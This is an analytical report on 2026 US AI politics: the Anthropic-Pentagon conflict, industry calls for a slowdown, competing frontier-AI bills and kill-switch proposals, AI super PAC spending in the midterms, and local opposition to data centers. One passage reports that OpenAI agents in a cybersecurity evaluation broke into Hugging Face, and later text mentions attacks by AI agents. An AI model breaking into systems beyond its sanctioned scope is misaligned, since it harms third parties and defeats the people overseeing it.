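Other labs did not take a common position. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and said the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, and trade associations representing many large technology companies also supported it.

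### Profit, safety and politics

The conflict involved Anthropic's commercial interests, its safety policy and its political associations. Sacks had said that the company talked about danger to make money. Anthropic stood to lose money by keeping its limits in the Pentagon dispute, which counts against a purely commercial explanation. But Sacks could still be partly right, because a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff, and Anthropic could not have known how severe the punishment would be.

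The two limits also differ from most AI safety policy. Mass surveillance is a civil liberties issue, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough. That objection relates to human control of AI, but neither limit resembles a requirement to publish a safety framework or to test whether models could help someone make biological weapons. Someone could side with the Pentagon on the contract and still support SB 53, or side with Anthropic and oppose it.

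The company's associations explain much of the hostility in the public statements but do little to settle either dispute. An official's previous job under Biden has no bearing on whether Claude can reliably identify a target. The administration sometimes put political differences aside. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Amodei and White House officials held what the company called "productive and constructive" talks about working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. But the improvement in relations was limited, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic.

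### What it cost

The conflict changed few safety rules. Anthropic offered the Pentagon looser terms of use than before, and in January Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. State laws on frontier models stayed in place.

The conflict made it more expensive to hold an unpopular position. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, according to the Northern District of California order. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government answered that the company's valuation had risen and that it "continues to speak freely", but Judge Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had suspended the measures since March.

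Anthropic kept speaking out, and in September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. Smaller companies might be more cautious, since few could afford to sue the Pentagon in two courts. Some customers may also avoid Anthropic even where the law lets them use its products. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

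The ruling could also affect safety training, because the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's built-in refusals as evidence of a security risk, and every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the precedent "troubling" because contractors could no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. If the decision stands, a lab that wants military work will have a reason to build fewer refusals into its models, or at least to say less about them.

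## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the deadlock in Congress

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The labs' leaders also wanted Congress to pass a law quickly. Congress had at least eight proposals, several with sponsors from both parties, but had passed none by early December.

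### What prompted the call

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

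People could sign the July statement without believing that anyone needed to slow down yet, though some signers did believe a slowdown was already needed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence.

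In his essay, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, but said pacing meant only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. That standard would be hard to write into law, because outsiders cannot see how fast a lab could have gone.

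### Trump's answer

Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that President Trump, in Ireland on September 13, blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen". The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was a "HOAX", no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China.

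Republican voters had heard for years that the investigation and the impeachments were Democratic attacks on Trump. By adding AI risk to that list, he gave them a party cue they could follow without forming a view about AI. The cue was blunter than Vice President Vance's 2025 speech in Paris, in which Vance accepted that some safety concerns were worth keeping.

In his posts, Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, his former AI czar, suspected almost the opposite, that the labs wanted rules because they would protect the labs from competitors. A single law is unlikely to both bankrupt Anthropic and entrench it. People in a political coalition often have incompatible reasons for the same position, so the contradiction doesn't prove that anyone was just following a cue. But it does mean that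 a Republican could oppose the labs' request without deciding how regulation would affect the labs.

In another post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His administration had used export controls against Anthropic in June. In these posts, Trump objects less to government power over AI than to Congress deciding how the president may use it.

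### "Slow yourselves down"

Unlike Trump, Sacks and Vance did not rest their arguments on the danger being imaginary. Sacks wrote that he would support a decision to slow down if the labs' unreleased models were frightening enough, but he told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. If the labs carried on as before, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slowdown was another attempt at regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". Vance said that a company building Frankenstein should stop building it before asking the government for rules.

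The argument is a fair test of the companies' sincerity. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to train a more powerful model, and a company that calls its own product dangerous while building it as fast as it can invites suspicion.

The usual reply is that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly even though all would do better by cooperating. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and it may not make anyone much safer if a less careful company builds the same model a few months later. Sacks had partly anticipated this reply by pointing out that the companies asking for a slowdown were the ones setting the pace, so they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence.

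Such a pact would help, but it would have no inspectors and would not bind anyone who stayed out. It might also break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. These are good reasons to want the government involved, but a lab should still take whatever precautions it can in the meantime.

House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with Sacks that the companies "can self-police", and warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. The warning about China applies to the ban Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. It applies less to Amodei's call for slower progress, and little to a law that only requires testing or disclosure.

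Johnson proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major labs. He told NBC that he would call the House back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not understand. On September 15 he said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. He had also signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

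### Republicans who departed from Trump

Several Republicans took the warnings more seriously than Trump did. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who was also in a close race, wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", but he thought the industry should regulate itself first and Congress could later put some of the industry's rules into law.

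These three had unusual freedom to disagree with Trump, because Rogers and Collins needed votes from outside their party and Tillis was retiring. Other Republicans may have shared their doubts and kept quiet, but there is little evidence either way. Senate Republicans held their policy lunch the day after Trump's "hoax" post, and several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

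Senator Josh Hawley's position is harder to attribute to electoral pressure, because the Missouri senator was not on the ballot. He was investigating AI's "existential risk" and had spent a year promoting his testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that the recent attacks by AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

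In October, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". He also partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan House bill, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). His support mattered more than a candidate's statement because his committee handles such bills. He took these positions despite Trump's posts and known opposition to new limits.

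### Democrats without a common plan

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a meeting of House Democrats to discuss options. Former President Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a priority, and wrote publicly that voluntary standards from a few technology companies "won't be enough".

Some Democrats wanted more investigation before Congress passed a law. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, and Representative Ted Lieu of California suggested one to his party's leaders for the next Congress. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went furthest, wanting to ban superintelligence.

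Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans but that members disagreed widely within both parties. The lack of a single Democratic position made negotiation harder because nobody could say what the party would accept. It also gave Republicans who wanted a safety law a choice of Democratic partners.

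### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate leaders' draft | John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), with Ted Cruz (R) | Require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks, and perhaps let the government block a release | No agreement on who runs the tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and allow emergency suspensions | Many Democrats reject its preemption of state laws |
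| Testing bill (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Leaders had not scheduled a vote |
| Lieu-Moran kill switch bill | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Not enough support for a floor vote |
| Kennedy kill switch bill | John Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that companies control | Any one senator could block his request to pass it without a vote |
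| Cantwell framework | Maria Cantwell (D) | Put frontier models under "constant oversight" by government and independent experts | Supporters of preemption want a national standard, which it does not discuss |
| Beyer-Jacobs proposal | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) | Create an agency to set standards, and let the government shut models down | Still an outline in October, and needs Republican votes |
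| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators | Republican leaders oppose a moratorium and Democrats disagree about one |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Hawley has sponsored other AI bills with Democrats, including the GUARD Act on chatbots and minors, the AI LEAD Act on liability and the bill on reporting job losses, but none of these focuses on catastrophic risk.

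### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill came from the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that he and Trahan had released in June.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill, as introduced, puts developers in three tiers and that each tier must also meet the requirements of those below it:

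- Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must publish and follow a safety framework and have an outside auditor check its compliance every year.
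- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard makes it stricter than California's SB 53, which leaves that judgment to the developer. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk cannot stop the model on its own but has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

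The bill would also restrain the government. A provisional suspension would expire after 45 days. A final one would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Companies could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. This process would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have had far more protection under these rules than it had against the export controls in June.

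Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, far more than under SB 53, or $10 million for defying an emergency order.

The sponsors changed the bill substantially between June and July. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework so far but its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. After the sponsors narrowed that provision, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

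The bill's supporters came from more than one side, including Encode AI, a safety advocacy group, and Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, although an office promoting a bill naturally collects praise for it. Bullock's change of mind is also evidence about partisan coding, since the bill's text had changed but its backers had not. At least among policy specialists, a bill's requirements could still win support.

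### The dispute over preemption

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal rules. Roll Call reported that the preemption would last three years.

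Many Democrats called even this narrower version a nonstarter. Beyer and Jacobs said they disliked the bill because of it. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, a position that leaves room for a deal on a stronger standard. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute answered that there would be no national framework unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption".

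Supporters of the state laws risked losing existing rules to a federal replacement that might prove weaker in practice. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write some of its most important rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. For those who wanted a federal law to replace the state laws, one that left them in place would only give companies another set of rules to follow.

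This is an ordinary policy disagreement, and legislators could bargain over which laws to override, for how long and when to start. But party probably makes a deal harder to reach. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules, so Democrats would give up laws that Democratic states enforce in exchange for rules written by a Trump appointee. Some of them might accept the same text under a Democratic president. That would not necessarily be partisan coding, because the value of a law depends on who carries it out.

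### The Senate leaders' talks

The negotiations with the most powerful sponsors failed without producing a public bill. Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Cruz, who chaired the committee in charge, worked with Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the draft. The draft would require companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Senators had not settled how much power to give the government and disagreed most over who would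 run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

Two of the Senate's most important Republicans were discussing a power to block AI models in the same week that Trump called the danger a hoax. In public, Thune said the bill was the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get any traction. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote and mentioned the short calendar and other priorities.

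By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that there was still no bipartisan agreement, and he said any committee action would have to wait until after the election.

Trump's opposition surely made Republican senators less willing to take risks for the bill, since he could veto it. But negotiators also disagreed over testing and preemption, and would have done so without him. The public record does not show which mattered more.

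### Who would control a kill switch

Members of both parties liked the idea of an off switch for dangerous models, but they differed mainly over who should control it. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control it and the government to stay out. Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act gives a similar power to the Commerce Secretary. Beyer and Jacobs also wanted the government to have an emergency switch.

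The division does not follow party lines. Moran and Obernolte, both Republicans, proposed government powers that Kennedy would withhold. Each side has a good argument. A company understands its own systems best and can act fastest, but it has a financial reason to wait. Officials lack that motive but might use the power against a company they dislike. Anthropic's experience made that risk easier to imagine.

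The proposals also assign the work to different parts of the government. Hawley wants the Energy Department to run the tests and said he would put "a little more process" around what the administration already did informally. Trahan preferred to have the work done in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus". She was criticizing the administration's secret reviews, but her point about public accountability is also reasonable.

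### Rivalry among Democrats

Party identity was a clearer obstacle in how Democrats treated colleagues who worked with Republicans. In September, Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI. By October, Hashim and Irwin reported, Democratic leaders particularly resented that Trahan had bypassed them in proposing the FRONTIER Act. That complaint was about who negotiated the bill rather than its contents.

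Cooperation continued despite the resentment. On September 16, Reps. Lori Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). However, Beyer later said he disliked the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan called "just the start". In October, Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, the same day Cantwell published her framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

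Democrats had a tactical reason to publish their own plans. Some feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress, to force through a bill of their choosing. They worried about the FRONTIER Act and the Senate leaders' draft, even though Democrats had helped write both. They also expected to gain seats, so a bill negotiated in January could be closer to what they wanted.

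### The lame-duck session and Amodei's second plan

In September, Kennedy predicted that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably during the lame duck too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). His prediction had held through early December. Democrats had won both chambers in November and were due to take control in January, so they had little reason to accept preemption on Republican terms. Cantwell was in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee.

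Amodei's proposals became more specific after the election. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier.

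Much of the plan resembles the FRONTIER Act, which already includes outside verification and a power to suspend a model's development. The main addition is the waiting period, which would slow AI progress more directly than the rest of the plan. It would also hinder Anthropic, which says AI now leads more than a quarter of its research and development. A rule that delays the strongest labs but not smaller ones seems poorly suited to capturing a market, though the plan's testing requirements could still favor companies that can afford them.

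Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the committees and the calendar, but they will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster or override a veto.

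## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

While AI bills stalled in Congress, AI investors, companies and employees spent heavily to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, three days after the midterms. Groups aligned with the industry had spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want safety rules or limits on AI companies had spent $44.4 million.

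*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals predate the committees' post-election reports, which were due on December 3. Donors gave far more than these groups spent on races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including money for groups that do not disclose their donors.

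### The networks

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties.

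Leading the Future supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. Their ads could contradict each other. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". These slogans appeal to ordinary party loyalty, so a win for either man would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

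The network also spent money on candidates who were almost certain to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which can earn a future legislator's gratitude cheaply and makes a super PAC's success rate look better.

Public First, the main AI safety network, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, but Sledge reports that the company barred it from spending the money on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and some of the company's researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. Anthropic's restriction may matter less than it appears to, because its money can cover the nonprofit's other costs and free other donors' money for elections.

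Like its rival, Public First has a separate arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its strategy depends on both parties coming to see AI safety as their own issue.

Two newer groups took a more partisan approach. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, lead Tomorrow Together. Gage, who calls both groups "AI populists", writes that they want to make the industry's money toxic and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry, which would code the issue as Democratic. They are also more concerned with who controls AI than with the technology itself, so not all of the $44.4 million was for preventing catastrophes.

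### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. He ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Supporters on LessWrong, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, urged one another to donate, and many commenters said they were giving the $7,000 maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently a record for a House candidate, according to Hashim's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

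Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge, using federal records, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Some months earlier, Irwin had predicted in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* that a loss would make other Democrats more afraid to regulate AI. The attack ads could have had that effect, since few state legislators can count on $15 million from allies. But Lasher, who won after Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he was endorsing "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (The Intercept, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future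 AI Super PAC*, 2026).

The primary is also poor evidence that money decides elections. The side that spent almost twice as much lost.

### Leading the Future pulls back

After the New York primary, the industry's super PACs became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future was also losing donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the network received no new donations in the third quarter. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected. A spokesman for Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor who had helped fund the launch, said Conway regretted donating. Hashim and Irwin argue that the network courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves.

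Brockman's other donations made it harder to present the industry's politics as neutral. In 2025 he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC allied with President Trump, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Who won in November

Democrats took both chambers of Congress on November 3. They gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, and more than 40 in the House. These were the most closely watched candidates with support from the two main networks, in the primary or the general election:

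| Candidate | Race | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First | Won |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | Public First | Won |
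| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | Public First | Won |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California 11th | Public First | Won |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | Public First | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | Lost |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | Public First | Lost |

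Every Democrat in the table won, and every Republican except Ricketts lost. Party predicted the results much better than the source of a candidate's money did. In Florida's 25th District, the industry network supported the Democrat, who won, and the safety network supported the Republican.

Leading the Future's largest general election expenditure was for Graham in South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's victories were in safe seats, and it finished with just over $20 million unspent.

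In Colorado, Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, one of the two House Republicans who had complained that the RAISE Act made New York a national regulator. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a San Francisco seat.

Another industry-aligned group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans in several Senate races. It spent $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, and both lost. Neither Michigan candidate dismissed the danger of AI as a hoax. Rogers had said in September that AI development must slow down, and his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, went further and called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

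Every candidate that Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten different candidates. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party.

### The backlash against data centers

Voters were much clearer about the data centers that train and run AI models, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures were outright bans, such as the one Edgewater, Florida, added to its city charter. Others set conditions, such as the financial and operating limits that Perry, Ohio, placed on large data center companies seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

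Trump defended data centers about nine weeks before the election. Axios' *Let data reign* quotes him saying towns should reject them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". He promised lower taxes and more jobs to places that accepted them, and warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." The investor Gavin Baker argued more carefully that newer facilities can use much less fresh water, that special electricity rates can make data centers pay for the power plants they need, and that construction employs many electricians and plumbers. In Quincy, Washington, data centers provide more than half of the property-tax base. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to Leading the Future, planned to spend $50 million promoting similar arguments, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

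Opposition to data centers remained bipartisan despite Trump's support for them. In an Annenberg survey, 61% of Americans opposed a new data center in their community, including 54% of Republicans. Republican candidates in competitive states had spent weeks softening their support for the projects, and a super PAC that Trump backed attacked Democrats over their own ties to data centers. The problems people expect, such as noise and higher electricity bills, affect neighbors of both parties and give them reasons to oppose a project regardless of their party's position.

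Most of this anger has little to do with catastrophic risk. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia partly by promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity. A company could satisfy these voters by paying for its own power or building in another county, but neither would make its models safer. Someone could also welcome a data center nearby and still want the government to test the models it runs.

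Opposition to data centers overlaps with concern about AI safety. If enough places refuse data centers, companies will have less computing power and may develop AI more slowly. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity. Some campaigns also combined the subjects. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But a legislator can vote to block a data center without taking a position on frontier models.

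### How much AI mattered to voters

Poll results seem to differ widely on how important AI was to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, under 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue, which put the subject joint 19th. The economy came first with 22%. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

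These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. The exit poll named the subject and asked how much it mattered, so a voter could call AI, the economy and several other issues major factors. The Times poll let people answer freely but allowed only one issue. The exit poll probably overstates how many votes AI changed, since people tend to say a serious subject is important when asked about it. The Times poll understates AI's influence, because an issue can affect a close decision without being the voter's main concern. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so its results don't distinguish voters who fear rogue AI from voters who are angry about their electricity bills.

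Campaigns treated AI as an issue that won votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. In nearly half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee suggested messages that mentioned AI and data centers, often attacking Republicans over tax breaks for developers. AI and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending. Campaigns test their messages and had little reason to waste money on this one, though they can misjudge what voters care about.

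The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit Hashim's view better. AI probably helped Democrats most by adding to complaints about jobs, electricity prices and corruption that already favored them. It may also matter to a small number of very committed voters. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said politics is about "stitching together intense voters", and there were many more of them to find than in 2022.

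### Separating the money from the wave

Measuring the super PACs' effect requires knowing how the same candidates would have done without them, which is very hard in a wave election. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, and most Republicans in competitive races were likely to lose regardless of who paid for the ads. Groups that attacked Republicans therefore look effective and groups that supported them look incompetent, even if neither changed any votes.

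Groups also choose where to spend. Tomorrow Together announced its campaign three weeks before the election, when it could already see which Republicans were in trouble. In Ohio, cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he beat Husted. That suggests a very large sum could not overcome the wave there, though smaller sums may still have made a difference in closer races.

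Heavily Democratic districts offer slightly better evidence of the money's effect, because a swing toward Democrats changed little there. Bores lost in Manhattan and Wiener won in San Francisco, both with backing from safety money. In Los Angeles, Guardrails Alliance opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, and he lost. Three races with different candidates and local disputes are too few to show that the money worked.

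### What happened to the two-party strategy

Public First had hoped to build support in both parties, but after the election it had far more allies in one than in the other. Republicans backed by industry money also lost, so the results do not show that voters punish Republicans for supporting AI safety. Republican politicians may still conclude that help from a safety group will not get them elected in a bad year for their party.

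The election also removed some of the Republicans most willing to disagree with Trump about AI. Collins and Rogers lost, and Senator Thom Tillis was already retiring. Hashim expects the heavy losses to encourage Republicans to defy Trump, making it easier for Senate Democrats to find the Republican votes they need. Hashim thinks Congress could pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. But Republicans may instead become less willing to defy Trump, since many of those who survived come from safer states, where a primary challenger is a bigger threat than a Democrat.

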